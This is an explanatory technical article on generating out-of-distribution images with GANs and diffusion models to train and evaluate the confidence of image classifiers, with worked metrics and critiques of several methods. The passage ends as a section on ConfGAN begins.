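# Using GANs to generate out-of-distribution images that look familiar or make classifiers overconfident

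## Out-of-distribution images, classifier confidence and GANs

An image classifier assigns each image to one of a fixed list of classes. Developers build it by showing a neural network many labelled images and adjusting the network until its answers match the labels. Researchers call new images from the same source and classes in-distribution, and a good classifier handles these well. Other images are out-of-distribution (OOD), a term that usually means they show none of the listed classes. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* that machine learning models commonly assume such images will never arrive. In practice they can, for example when a car's camera captures an object that belongs to none of the classes.

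A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that together learn to produce artificial images resembling those in a given collection. Since at least 2017, researchers have adapted GANs to produce out-of-distribution (OOD) images for training or testing classifiers.

### How a classifier arrives at its confidence

Take a classifier for traffic signs. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, one of the test cases in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks* (2025), holds about 40,000 images in 43 classes. A network trained on it ends in 43 numbers, one score (or logit) per class. The scores can be any size, positive or negative. A last step, the softmax function, turns them into probabilities:

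$$p_i = \frac{e^{f_i}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}$$

Here $f_i$ is the score for class $i$. The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the total makes the probabilities sum to one. The classifier picks the class with the largest probability as the label, and that probability is its confidence, also called the maximum softmax probability.

Softmax has no output for "none of these". Suppose a classifier knows only three signs (stop, yield and speed limit) and is shown a photo of a cat. If the scores are 2, 0.5 and 0, their exponentials are 7.39, 1.65 and 1, and the probabilities are 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10. The classifier therefore labels the cat a stop sign with 74% confidence. Scores of −3, −4.5 and −5 would give the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The classifier can therefore label the cat a stop sign even if the cat matches every sign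 badly, as long as it matches the other two worse.

The exponential also grows fast, so raising the stop-sign score from 2 to 4 in the same example lifts the confidence from 74% to 95%. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) attribute many high-confidence errors to this growth. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. Researchers have since proved that, for a common family of networks, confidence can stay high arbitrarily far from the training data.

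An obvious remedy is to add a class for everything else. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Mishra, Tailor and Lone, 2026) describes a traffic-sign system, run on vehicle hardware, that has an "unknown" class. In heavy rain, the system's detector mistook a brake light, blurred by droplets on the lens, for a sign, and the classifier labelled it "unknown" with 83% confidence. But the extra class needs training examples, and its performance depends heavily on which ones are chosen. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports on a network trained to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "other" class. The network placed bottles and cans in "other", since these resemble cups, but failed to place hamsters and mice there, since these are closer to porcupines. Suitable examples are hard to find, which is one reason to try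 generating them.

### New classes and changed appearances

An image can differ from the training data in what it shows or in how it looks. A semantic shift introduces a class that was absent from training. A covariate shift changes the distribution of images, $p(x)$, but not the correct labels for a given image, $p(y|x)$, as when a stop sign is half covered in snow. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) treats the two shifts as separate axes and argues that standard large benchmarks mix them. For example, testing an object classifier on photographs of places changes both the classes and the look of the images.

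Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use the same two axes to name the kinds of image that their GANs are meant to produce. With traffic signs the scheme looks like this:

| | Shows a training class | Shows no training class |
|---|---|---|
| Looks like the training data | In-distribution image: an ordinary photo of a stop sign | Near OOD image: a red octagonal shop sign |
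| Looks unlike the training data | Shifted image: a stop sign half covered in snow | Far OOD image: a cat |

Researchers disagree about whether shifted images count as OOD. Mukhoti and colleagues say they do. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely cited benchmark suite, counts them as in-distribution, because a classifier should still recognise a blurry dog as a dog. A detector that rejects the snowy stop sign is therefore correct under the first definition but wrong under the second. The second makes more sense for driving, since the car still has to stop at the sign.

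Detectors often confuse changes in appearance with new classes. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) concludes from its experiments that leading methods rely heavily on changes in appearance, even though they are meant to find new classes. These methods do well on far OOD images, where both class and appearance have changed, but they wrongly reject images of known classes whose appearance has shifted. Near OOD images are a harder and more informative test because detectors can't use appearance to identify them.

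Researchers have no agreed way to measure how near OOD images are to the training data. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, Zhang and colleagues sorted OOD images by content. For ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, they found content too ambiguous and instead sorted test sets by how badly existing detectors performed on them. A "near" ImageNet test set is therefore one on which those detectors did badly, and its images don't necessarily look much like the training data.

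### How to score a detector

An OOD detector gives each image a score and compares it with a threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the simplest version, which uses the classifier's confidence as the score, accepts the image as in-distribution if the confidence is above the threshold, and otherwise rejects it. This can work even when confidence is badly inflated. Their digit classifier averaged 91% confidence on random noise, but it was usually even more confident on real digits, so a threshold could still help separate the two.

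Two metrics summarise how well a detector separates in-distribution images from OOD images. To illustrate both, suppose three in-distribution images get confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two OOD images get 0.7 and 0.5.

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen in-distribution image scores as more familiar than a randomly chosen OOD image. The example has six possible pairs. The in-distribution images at 0.9 and 0.8 score higher than both OOD images, and the one at 0.6 scores higher than the OOD image at 0.5 but lower than the one at 0.7. Five of the six pairs are therefore in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.83. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of in-distribution images accepted against the share of OOD images accepted as the threshold moves, and the area under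 it equals the probability that a random pair is in the right order.

FPR95 is the share of OOD images accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution images. With only three in-distribution images, reaching 95% means accepting all three, so the threshold must be just below 0.6. The OOD image at 0.7 is then accepted and the one at 0.5 is rejected, so FPR95 is 50%. Some papers report the complement, the true negative rate, which here is also 50%.

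AUROC and FPR95 can give quite different impressions of the same improvement. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) improved on the plain confidence score by dividing the logits by a constant before softmax and making a tiny change to each image. For one network trained on CIFAR-10, with reduced ImageNet photographs as OOD images, AUROC rose only from 91.0% to 92.1%, while FPR95 fell from 45.6% to 25.5%. Someone choosing a detector by AUROC alone might have dismissed the change. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and error, explains that both measures matter in practice because a deployed detector runs at one threshold, while AUROC covers all of them.

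FPR95 figures from different papers should be compared with caution, because papers define the measure differently. Liang and colleagues treat in-distribution images as the "positive" class, which gives the definition above. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD images as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of in-distribution images rejected when the detector catches 95% of OOD images. In the small example, catching both OOD images means rejecting everything up to 0.7, including one of the three in-distribution images, so FPR95 is 33% instead of 50%. AUROC is the same under both definitions. It also doesn't account for how rare OOD images are. If one image in a thousand is OOD, a threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images will reject about 50 of them for every OOD image present.

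The confidence score does poorly on hard images. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet and found an average FPR95 above 60% for confidence and similar scores. They argue that the fault is basic, because confidence measures how clearly one known class beats the others, not whether the image belongs to any of them. A cat-dog classifier may be highly confident about an airplane that has a feature useful for separating cats from dogs. Conversely, an ImageNet photo that shows several objects gets low confidence because several labels fit, even though it is in-distribution. When Li and colleagues used confidence to separate such photos from photos of new classes, the AUROC was only about 0.6.

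Detectors that use the features a network computes before its final scores have a related problem. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Training had not required the network to learn what distinguishes dogs from cats, so a detector based on distance from the training images in feature space reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance.

### What a standard GAN learns

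Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the method. One network, the generator $G$, takes a list of random numbers $z$, the latent vector, and turns it into an image $G(z)$. The other network, the discriminator $D$, takes an image and outputs the probability that it came from the real collection. The two networks share one objective and push it in opposite directions:

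$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The first term is an average over real images, and it is highest, at zero, when the discriminator gives every real image a probability of 1. The second is an average over generated images, and it is highest when the discriminator gives every generated image a probability of 0. A discriminator that gives 0.9 to real images and 0.1 to generated ones scores about −0.21 in total, while one that cannot tell them apart and gives 0.5 to everything scores about −1.39. The discriminator is trained to raise the total and the generator to lower it. The generator does not affect the first term, so it can only lower the total by making images that the discriminator rates as real.

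In practice, training alternates between one or more small adjustments to the discriminator and one to the generator. Early on, the generated images are so poor that the second term gives the generator almost no guidance, so Goodfellow and colleagues recommend training it to maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead, which has the same endpoint.

To see what that endpoint is, hold the generator fixed and ask for the best possible discriminator. Goodfellow and colleagues show that it is

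$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

where $p_g$ is the distribution of generated images. An image three times as common in the real data as in the generator's output gets 0.75. An image that the generator makes and the real data never contain gets 0. Now suppose a generator trained on traffic signs sometimes produces a cat. The best discriminator gives every cat a probability of 0, and the generator can lower the objective by making fewer cats and more signs. The pressure disappears only when $p_g$ equals $p_{\text{data}}$. At that point the best discriminator outputs one half everywhere and the objective stands at −log 4, the −1.39 from above. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that no other generator does as well. A perfectly trained GAN would therefore produce in-distribution images and nothing else, in the same proportions as the training data.

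Real GANs fall short of this. The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that is optimal at every step. Goodfellow and colleagues warn that the generator can map many latent vectors to the same image and lose the variety of the data. Ordinary GANs also produce malformed images, some of which show no class. But these failures are accidental, so they give no control over whether an image looks like the training data, what it shows or how confident a classifier is about it.

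### Getting OOD images from a GAN

A GAN can be made to generate OOD images by changing its objective. In *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017) note that the original objective recovers the in-distribution, and add a term that rewards the generator for images on which a classifier spreads its probability evenly over the classes. The original terms keep the images close to the training data, while the new term pushes them away from any class. Mukhoti and colleagues likewise change only the generator's loss. In *Good Semi-supervised Learning That Requires a Bad GAN*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2017) also favour a generator that does not match the data, showing that a classifier learning from a mix of labelled and unlabelled data gains most from one.

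Another way is to keep the standard objective and change the training set. A GAN trained on shop signs will produce shop signs, which are OOD images to a traffic-sign classifier. The proof now helps the user, because matching the training distribution means producing OOD images. This method requires an existing collection of OOD images, so the GAN adds quantity and variation more than novelty. If the collection contains traffic signs, the GAN will produce those too.

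Another method is to search the latent vectors of a trained GAN without changing the GAN itself. The search starts from some $z$ and adjusts it until the image $G(z)$ meets a chosen condition, such as high confidence from a particular classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues moved in a straight line between latent vectors and got a row of digits in which one gradually turns into another. The stretch between two digits is a natural place to look for a shape that is neither. Salehi and colleagues describe anomaly detectors that search for a latent vector that reproduces a given test image, and treat failure as evidence that the image is abnormal. Those detectors assume that a GAN trained on normal images has no latent vector for an abnormal one, so a search for OOD images can succeed only where flaws in the generator make that assumption false.

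### Training a classifier and testing one

Lee and colleagues generate images to train a classifier. The classifier learns to give these images low confidence, in the hope that it will do the same with real OOD images later. The method can tolerate some mistakes. If a few of the generated images do show a stop sign, the many correctly labelled examples of stop signs can outweigh them. Lee and colleagues even say that their GAN need not produce explicit OOD samples so long as the classifier improves, which can be tested on separate, real images. This tolerance has limits, and training on outliers can do harm even when the outliers are genuine. Li and colleagues found that teaching a CIFAR-10 classifier to give real OOD images low confidence cut its accuracy on shifted images by more than 10%.

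Mukhoti and colleagues generate images to test detectors, and they use the label "OOD" to judge whether each answer is right. If the "OOD" image with confidence 0.7 in the small example turns out to show a stop sign, then the label was wrong and the detector made no error. Moving that image to the in-distribution side puts every pair in the right order and raises the AUROC from 0.83 to 1.

Such images contaminate a test set labelled OOD, and even modest contamination can distort the results considerably. If one in ten images in the test set actually shows a training class, a perfect detector will score those images like any other familiar image, so it will separate them from in-distribution images only at chance. Its measured AUROC will be 0.95 and its FPR95 9.5%, when the true values are 1 and 0. A worse detector would also make genuine errors, so contamination accounts for a larger share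 of a better detector's apparent errors. Curators of photographic test sets take care to avoid contamination. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, leave out 1,203 photographs from one source because they overlap with CIFAR classes.

Unlike a photograph, a generated image comes with no record of what it shows. When a classifier labels one "stop sign" with 99% confidence, either the classifier is wrong or the generator has drawn a stop sign, and the confidence score is not enough to tell which. Training the generator to produce high-confidence images makes this harder to tell, because one easy way to get a high stop-sign score is to draw a stop sign.

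## Training a GAN to produce images at the edge of the training data

Lee and colleagues train a classifier to be unsure about images just outside its training data, and train a GAN alongside it to supply those images. Later papers on generated outliers (OOD images used for training) still use this method as their GAN baseline, including papers from 2025 that generate images in other ways.

### The confidence loss

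A standard classifier learns by lowering its cross-entropy, which for each image is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives the correct label. A stop sign that gets 0.9 for "stop" costs 0.11, and one that gets 0.1 costs 2.30. Lee and colleagues add a second term for OOD images and call the total the confidence loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{in}}(x,y)}\left[-\log P_\theta(y|x)\right] + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{out}}(x)}\left[KL\left(\mathcal{U}(y)\,\|\,P_\theta(y|x)\right)\right]$$

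Here $\theta$ stands for the classifier's weights, $P_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability it gives class $y$, and $\beta$ sets how much the second term counts. $\mathcal{U}$ is the uniform distribution, which gives every class the same probability. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. With $K$ classes it works out as

$$KL(\mathcal{U}\,\|\,P) = -\log K - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \log p_i$$

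Suppose a classifier with ten classes gives an OOD image 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of the other nine. The natural logarithms are −0.09 and −4.61, so their average over the ten classes is −4.15. The KL is 4.15 minus log 10 (2.30), or about 1.85 nats. If the classifier gives every class 0.1, the KL is 0.

The version of the KL that Lee and colleagues chose penalises near-certainty much more heavily than the reverse, $KL(P\,\|\,\mathcal{U})$. Nearly all of the 1.85 comes from the nine small probabilities. If they shrink to 0.001 each, confidence rises only from 0.91 to 0.991, but the KL more than doubles, to 3.92. The same change would raise the reverse KL only from 1.80 to 2.23, and it could never exceed 2.30.

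### Why the outliers should be close to the data

The second term needs OOD images, but nobody can collect examples of every kind of input a classifier might receive. Lee and colleagues argue that images close to the training data help most. They illustrate this with two classes of points, each drawn from a Gaussian (a bell-shaped cluster), on a plane that runs from −50 to 50 in each direction. When they scattered 100 outliers over the whole plane, the classifier stayed overconfident around the clusters. When they drew the 100 outliers from a smaller square, from −20 to 20 in each direction, the classifier was confident only on the clusters and unsure everywhere else, even in the far corners, where it had no training points.

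Their explanation is that uncertainty learned near the data may spread outwards. They found some support for this with SVHN, a collection of photographed house-number digits. Real photographs worked better than synthetic noise as training outliers for an SVHN classifier.

### A generator with two opposing terms

To get outliers near the data without collecting any, Lee and colleagues change the GAN objective to

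$$\min_G \max_D \; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{P_G(x)}\left[KL\left(\mathcal{U}(y)\,\|\,P_\theta(y|x)\right)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{in}}(x)}\left[\log D(x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{P_G(x)}\left[\log(1-D(x))\right]$$

where $P_G$ is the distribution of generated images. The last two terms are the standard GAN objective, which pulls generated images towards the training data. The first is the KL term from the confidence loss, now averaged over generated images. It pushes them towards places where the classifier is unsure.

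The table shows how the terms combine for four images that a digit generator might make, with $\beta$ set to 1. The values are invented for illustration.

| Generated image | $D(x)$ | $\log(1-D(x))$ | KL | Generator's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clean 7 | 0.5 | −0.69 | 1.85 | 1.16 |
| A shape halfway between a 4 and a 9 | 0.4 | −0.51 | 1.54 | 1.03 |
| A pen stroke that resembles no digit in particular | 0.4 | −0.51 | 0.10 | −0.41 |
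| Random static | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The stray pen stroke has the lowest loss because it looks like handwriting but belongs to no class. The clean 7 has a high KL term, and the GAN term does not lower the loss for the static. The shape between a 4 and a 9 does almost as badly as the clean 7, because a classifier that gives 0.46 to each of two digits and 0.01 to each of the rest is still nearly certain that the image is none of the other eight. The objective therefore favours images outside all the classes over images on the border between two.

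This method assumes the classifier is already unsure about unfamiliar images. An ordinary digit classifier that is 91% confident on noise would give the generator poor guidance. Lee and colleagues use the classifier as a rough substitute for a model of how common each image is in the training data. Dai and colleagues' related GAN used a separate, pre-trained model for this, which takes a lot of resources to build.

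### Training the three networks together

The GAN needs a suitably unsure classifier, and the classifier needs the GAN's images to become one. Lee and colleagues therefore train them jointly, repeating three steps:

1. Take a batch of real images and a batch of generated ones, and adjust the discriminator to separate them better.
2. Generate a new batch, and adjust the generator to lower $\log(1-D(G(z))) + \beta\,KL$.
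3. Generate another batch, and adjust the classifier to lower its cross-entropy on labelled real images plus $\beta\,KL$ on the generated ones.

When the classifier gives roughly uniform outputs on the generated images, the KL term is near zero and the GAN term pulls the generator towards the data. As the images come to resemble real digits, the classifier becomes more confident about them, because it still has to label real digits correctly. The KL term then rises and pushes the generator away from the data.

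Steps 2 and 3 both lower the KL term, so the generator and the classifier share that objective. Training pushes the generator toward images on which the classifier already has low confidence, rather than images that make it overconfident. A later method, ConfGAN, instead rewards images that the classifier labels with high confidence.

Lee and colleagues' argument that the procedure must converge does not hold as stated. It relies on the procedure steadily lowering the objective, but step 1 raises it.

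### What the generator produced, and whether it helped

Lee and colleagues first tried the generator on two-dimensional data from a mixture of two Gaussians. An ordinary GAN placed its points in the dense middle of the data, while the modified one placed them around the edge. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the modified GAN's images looked less like digits than the ordinary GAN's, although some still looked like new digits. In both demonstrations, they first trained the classifier with ready-made outliers and then trained the GAN against it.

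The main experiments used VGGNet, a 13-layer image network, trained on either SVHN or CIFAR-10. The OOD images came from the other of the two, from TinyImageNet (a 200-class subset of ImageNet) and from LSUN (photographs of scenes such as rooms and buildings). The next table gives the true negative rate (100% minus FPR95), using the classifier's confidence as the detection score.

| Training data | OOD images | Ordinary training | With the GAN | With the GAN and a diversity term |
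|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 47.4% | 90.1% | 92.3% |
| SVHN | TinyImageNet | 49.0% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| SVHN | LSUN | 46.3% | 98.9% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 13.7% | 25.4% | 13.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 13.6% | 35.0% | 44.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 14.0% | 39.1% | 49.1% |

The method nearly solved the SVHN tests, where the training images are digits and the OOD images are not, but on CIFAR-10 it still missed most OOD images. The diversity term, which penalises generated images for resembling one another, helped on TinyImageNet and LSUN but eliminated the gain on SVHN, and Lee and colleagues left it optional. Classification accuracy hardly changed, rising from 80.1% to 81.4% on CIFAR-10 and staying at 93.8% on SVHN.

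In the same experiments, images from an ordinary GAN often helped too, though always less than those from the modified one. The odd images an ordinary GAN makes by accident can serve as outliers. Images from the modified GAN also worked better than real outliers from a single dataset, since those real outliers did not help CIFAR-10 classifiers with other kinds of OOD images.

The experiments make the gains look better than they are, because Lee and colleagues used 1,000 images from each OOD dataset to choose $\beta$, the learning rate and the batch size, and then reported the best test result for each method. A developer who doesn't know which OOD images will turn up cannot tune a classifier this way.

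The CIFAR-10 classifier also started out weak. Its AUROC on LSUN was 40.7% under ordinary training, which is worse than chance, and training with the GAN raised it to 75.1%. The CIFAR-10 network that Liang and colleagues tested reached an AUROC of 91.0% on downsized ImageNet photographs using only its confidence scores, without training on outliers.

### Do the images cover the boundary?

*Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues, 2019) criticizes the two-Gaussian demonstration because Lee and colleagues trained the classifier on outliers from a small square around the data before training the GAN. The classifier therefore already had the information about nearby outliers that the GAN was supposed to discover. In a realistic case, nobody has those outliers, since the GAN is meant to produce them.

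Vernekar and colleagues repeated the experiment without the early training. Their two clusters were centred 20 units apart, and they counted anything more than three standard deviations from both centres as OOD. After much tuning, the GAN produced points close to the data, but they covered only parts of the boundary and lacked variety. Vernekar and colleagues suggest that the loss rewards points where the classifier is unsure without requiring them to surround the data. They expect the problem to be worse for images, which have far more than two dimensions.

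The objection is weaker for the MNIST pictures, because the early training there used only random noise, which looks nothing like a digit. It doesn't affect the VGGNet measurements, which come from real test images, but it does undermine the explanation for them. Higher detection rates don't show that the generated images lie along the boundary, and an ordinary GAN, which has no term to push images toward the boundary, often helped too.

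### Confidence far from the data

Vernekar and colleagues' second objection would apply even if the generated images covered the boundary perfectly. It concerns networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input. As an input moves in any fixed direction, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves, and from there each score changes at a constant rate.

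If two classes have equal scores at the edge of the data, and moving outwards raises one score by 0.2 per unit of distance and the other by 0.1, then after 10 units the gap is 1 and the confidence is 73%. After 50 units the gap is 5 and the confidence is 99%. Matthias Hein and colleagues had proved that confidence approaches 100% like this in almost every direction, unless the fastest-rising scores rise at exactly the same rate. The confidence loss can make the scores equal at the boundary, but it doesn't force them to rise at the same rate beyond it.

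Vernekar and colleagues tested this with outliers placed closely around the two clusters. The classifier trained with the confidence loss was highly confident about many points further out. In the earlier toy experiment by Lee and colleagues, uncertainty did spread to the far corners, but their outliers covered a whole square, which constrains the classifier much more than a thin ring around each cluster. The confidence loss also worked well when Vernekar and colleagues spread their outliers over the entire plane. The toy experiment therefore supports using outliers from the general neighbourhood of the data, but gives little reason to think that outliers at the boundary alone are enough.

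It is less clear how much this matters for images. Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so an image cannot move indefinitely far from the data, and Vernekar and colleagues accept that the theorem does not apply directly. But they argue from the toy example that high confidence can appear well within a limited range.

### Adding a reject class

They instead add a "reject" class to the classifier and train it on the outliers. Because confidence grows with distance, the classifier will confidently reject distant inputs if the reject score rises fastest in every outward direction. This happened in the toy experiment even when the outliers lay only near the boundary, but Vernekar and colleagues could not prove that training will always produce such a solution.

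Lee and colleagues had already tried an extra class and found it worse than the confidence loss. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with SVHN photographs as the outliers. At the usual threshold, it rejected none of the LSUN images with the extra class and 10.5% with the confidence loss. Vernekar and colleagues suggest that the outliers did not follow the boundary of the training data well. That is plausible, since SVHN's photographs of house numbers occupy one small part of the space outside CIFAR-10 and don't surround it.

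A reject class therefore needs outliers on all sides of the training data. To make them, the same group replaced the GAN with a variational autoencoder in a follow-up, *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues, 2019). A variational autoencoder is a pair of networks that compresses an image into a few numbers (its code) and then rebuilds it. For MNIST, the code has 8 numbers and the image has 784 pixels. Small changes to the code move the image in 8 directions that keep it looking like a digit, which leaves 776 directions that lead away from digits. The first kind of outlier is a training image moved a short way in a random combination of those 776 directions, which mostly changes the background. To make the second kind, which changes the digit itself, they fit a Gaussian to the codes of each class and built images from points on the surface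 that encloses 95% of that class's codes.

This worked very well on some tests. For a classifier trained on Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothes) and tested on handwritten digits, FPR95 was 4.1%, compared with 87.4% for the GAN method of Lee and colleagues. For a classifier trained on MNIST and tested on handwritten letters, the figures were 1.6% and 31.0%. In both tests, the GAN method did slightly worse than simply using an ordinary classifier's confidence, which scored 84.5% and 28.0%.

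Vernekar and colleagues' method showed no such gain on the harder test of telling digits 5–9 from a training set of 0–4. Its FPR95 was 23.0%, compared with 21.9% for the GAN method and 18.2% for plain confidence. All their images were greyscale. They also changed both the source of the outliers and the type of classifier, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped.

### Shielding each class separately

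*UQGAN* (Oberdiek, Fink and Rottmann, 2022) is another response to the coverage problem. It keeps the GAN but gives it a smaller task, surrounding each class with its own generated images instead of surrounding all the data at once. It uses a conditional GAN, whose generator receives a class label along with its random numbers. Given the label "cat", the generator should produce images that are close to cats but are not cats.

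Such an image might show a dog, which could be another training class. Labelling it OOD would then be wrong, so Oberdiek and colleagues replace softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each class. They use the generated image to train only the "cat" output, so the "dog" output can still be high for it. Unlike softmax probabilities, these outputs can all be low at once, which lets the classifier indicate that an image belongs to none of the classes.

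An autoencoder first learns to compress the training images into codes. The GAN then learns to produce new codes, which the autoencoder turns into images. One term in the generator's loss rewards codes whose images the classifier places outside the requested class. Another term pushes the generator to spread its codes around the class. For each real image's code, this term measures the angle between the directions to each pair of generated codes and adds $-\log(\text{angle}/\pi)$. A pair on opposite sides of the real code adds 0, while a pair 18 degrees apart adds 2.30. On two-dimensional data, this term led the generator to surround both clusters without any early training on ready-made outliers. The term clearly helped on MNIST, but its effect was less clear on CIFAR-10, where codes have 128 numbers instead of 32.

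Oberdiek and colleagues trained classifiers on the first five CIFAR-10 classes and tested them on a pool of OOD images from the other five classes, LSUN, SVHN, Fashion-MNIST and MNIST. FPR95 was 87.7% for plain confidence, 85.0% for the method of Lee and colleagues and 45.8% for UQGAN. Adding dropout, which averages many predictions made with random parts of the network switched off, lowered UQGAN's FPR95 to 43.5%.

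Most of that improvement comes from SVHN, which supplies over 40% of the OOD images in the pool. FPR95 on SVHN fell from 85.5% with the older GAN to 6.0% with UQGAN. If the five sources counted equally, UQGAN's overall FPR95 would be about 63% instead of 46%. On the five remaining CIFAR-10 classes, which are the near OOD images in the test, UQGAN scored 86.9%, hardly better than the older method's 88.5%. Oberdiek and colleagues write that the gains are especially pronounced on the most similar datasets, but the largest gain in their breakdown is on SVHN. The near classes are difficult whatever outliers the classifier is trained on. Even a classifier trained on real images from all five OOD sources still accepted 81% of the near OOD images.

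The autoencoder is more likely than class-by-class shielding to have produced the gain. An earlier method called GEN also trains a GAN on an autoencoder's codes, but without class labels, and it reached 45.4% in the same test. On the simpler MNIST dataset, the original method of Lee and colleagues did about as well as UQGAN.

### The same aim with diffusion models

Recent work mostly replaces the GAN with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image by removing the noise in many small steps. Researchers usually steer Stable Diffusion, a pretrained text-to-image model, towards the edge of the classifier's training data.

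Liao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BOOD*, start from the training images nearest a boundary between classes. To find them, they first train a network to turn each training image into a list of numbers, its features, in the format that Stable Diffusion uses for words. They then change these features in small steps that make the correct class less likely, count the steps until the predicted class changes, and select the 5% of images that need the fewest. They move the features of these images across the boundary and two steps beyond, then insert the result into the text prompt in place of the class name. With 1,000 images per class, this gives 100,000 outliers for a dataset of 100 classes.

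Liao and colleagues cross the boundary from one class into another, whereas Lee and colleagues looked for images that resemble no class. An image that goes too far in Liao and colleagues' method may therefore simply show the second class. They tried between zero and five extra steps and found that two worked best. When they left out the crossing, the classifier learned to reject pictures made from ordinary training features. AUROC fell to 7.8%, meaning the detector ranked nearly every in-distribution image as less familiar than the OOD images.

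Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GOOD*, leave the text prompt alone and steer the drawing process. They ask Stable Diffusion for an image of a training class, and at each denoising step they nudge the image in a direction that makes it less familiar to an existing classifier. They measure familiarity in two ways. One is the distance from the image's features to those of nearby training images. The other is the energy, computed from the class scores as

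$$E(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$$

Energy depends on the overall level of a classifier's scores, which softmax discards. Scores of 2, 0.5 and 0 give the same probabilities as scores of −3, −4.5 and −5, but the energies are −2.31 and 2.69. The second energy is higher because the image matches every class badly. Gao and colleagues combine 23,000 images, some made with weak nudges and others with strong ones, to get outliers at a range of distances from the data.

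Both papers train classifiers on 100-class datasets, CIFAR-100 and a subset of ImageNet, and average the results over several OOD test sets. Their main baseline is DreamOOD, a 2023 diffusion method.

| Method | CIFAR-100: FPR95 | CIFAR-100: AUROC | ImageNet-100: FPR95 | ImageNet-100: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 80.2% | 76.5% | 48.1% | 90.0% |
| Lee and colleagues' GAN | 87.4% | 69.2% | 85.4% | 67.0% |
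| DreamOOD | 40.3% | 90.2% | 38.8% | 92.0% |
| BOOD | 10.7% | 97.4% | 35.4% | 92.4% |
| GOOD | 19.5% | 94.7% | 17.7% | 96.3% |

The GAN did worse than using no outliers. It also lowered classification accuracy by about 8 points on ImageNet-100 and 9 on CIFAR-100, although Lee and colleagues saw no such loss with ten classes. The two papers report identical GAN figures for ImageNet-100, so these appear to come from a single measurement.

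The methods in the table differ in more than image quality, however. The GAN learned only from the classifier's training data, while Stable Diffusion learned from a vast collection of captioned web images, some of which may well resemble those in the test sets. The newer methods also train the classifier with a different, energy-based loss.

Much of GOOD's lead over BOOD on ImageNet-100 comes from how it scores test images. With energy alone as the detection score, GOOD's FPR95 is 30.8%, 4.6 points better than BOOD's. The remaining 13 points come from a new score that combines energy with feature distance. Gao and colleagues weight the two by comparing the feature distances of the whole test set with those of held-out in-distribution images. A deployed classifier that judges images one at a time would not have the distances for a whole test set. On CIFAR-100, BOOD's figures are better, and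 Gao and colleagues leave BOOD out of their table for that dataset.

BOOD's results also depend less on precise boundaries than its design suggests. When Liao and colleagues replaced the guided steps with random noise added to the features, FPR95 on CIFAR-100 rose from 10.7% to 19.0%, still far below DreamOOD's 40.3%. Near OOD images remain hard to detect. On NINCO and SSB-hard, two near OOD test sets for ImageNet-100, BOOD's FPR95 was 54.4% and 75.5%, only 2 to 3 points better than DreamOOD's.

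Neither method guarantees that its outliers fall outside the training classes. Gao and colleagues generated hens with distorted combs, feathers and claws, but the images keep the overall look of a hen, and some may just show odd-looking hens. Training on such images lowered the classifier's accuracy on ImageNet-100 only slightly, from 87.6% to 87.2%.

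## Training a GAN to find images the classifier is confident about

Lee and colleagues train a generator to make images that leave the classifier unsure. Sricharan and Srivastava (2018), in *Building robust classifiers through generation of confident out of distribution examples*, instead generate images outside the training data that the classifier still labels with high confidence. Their method, ConfGAN, then trains the classifier to be unsure about these images.

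### Why such images exist

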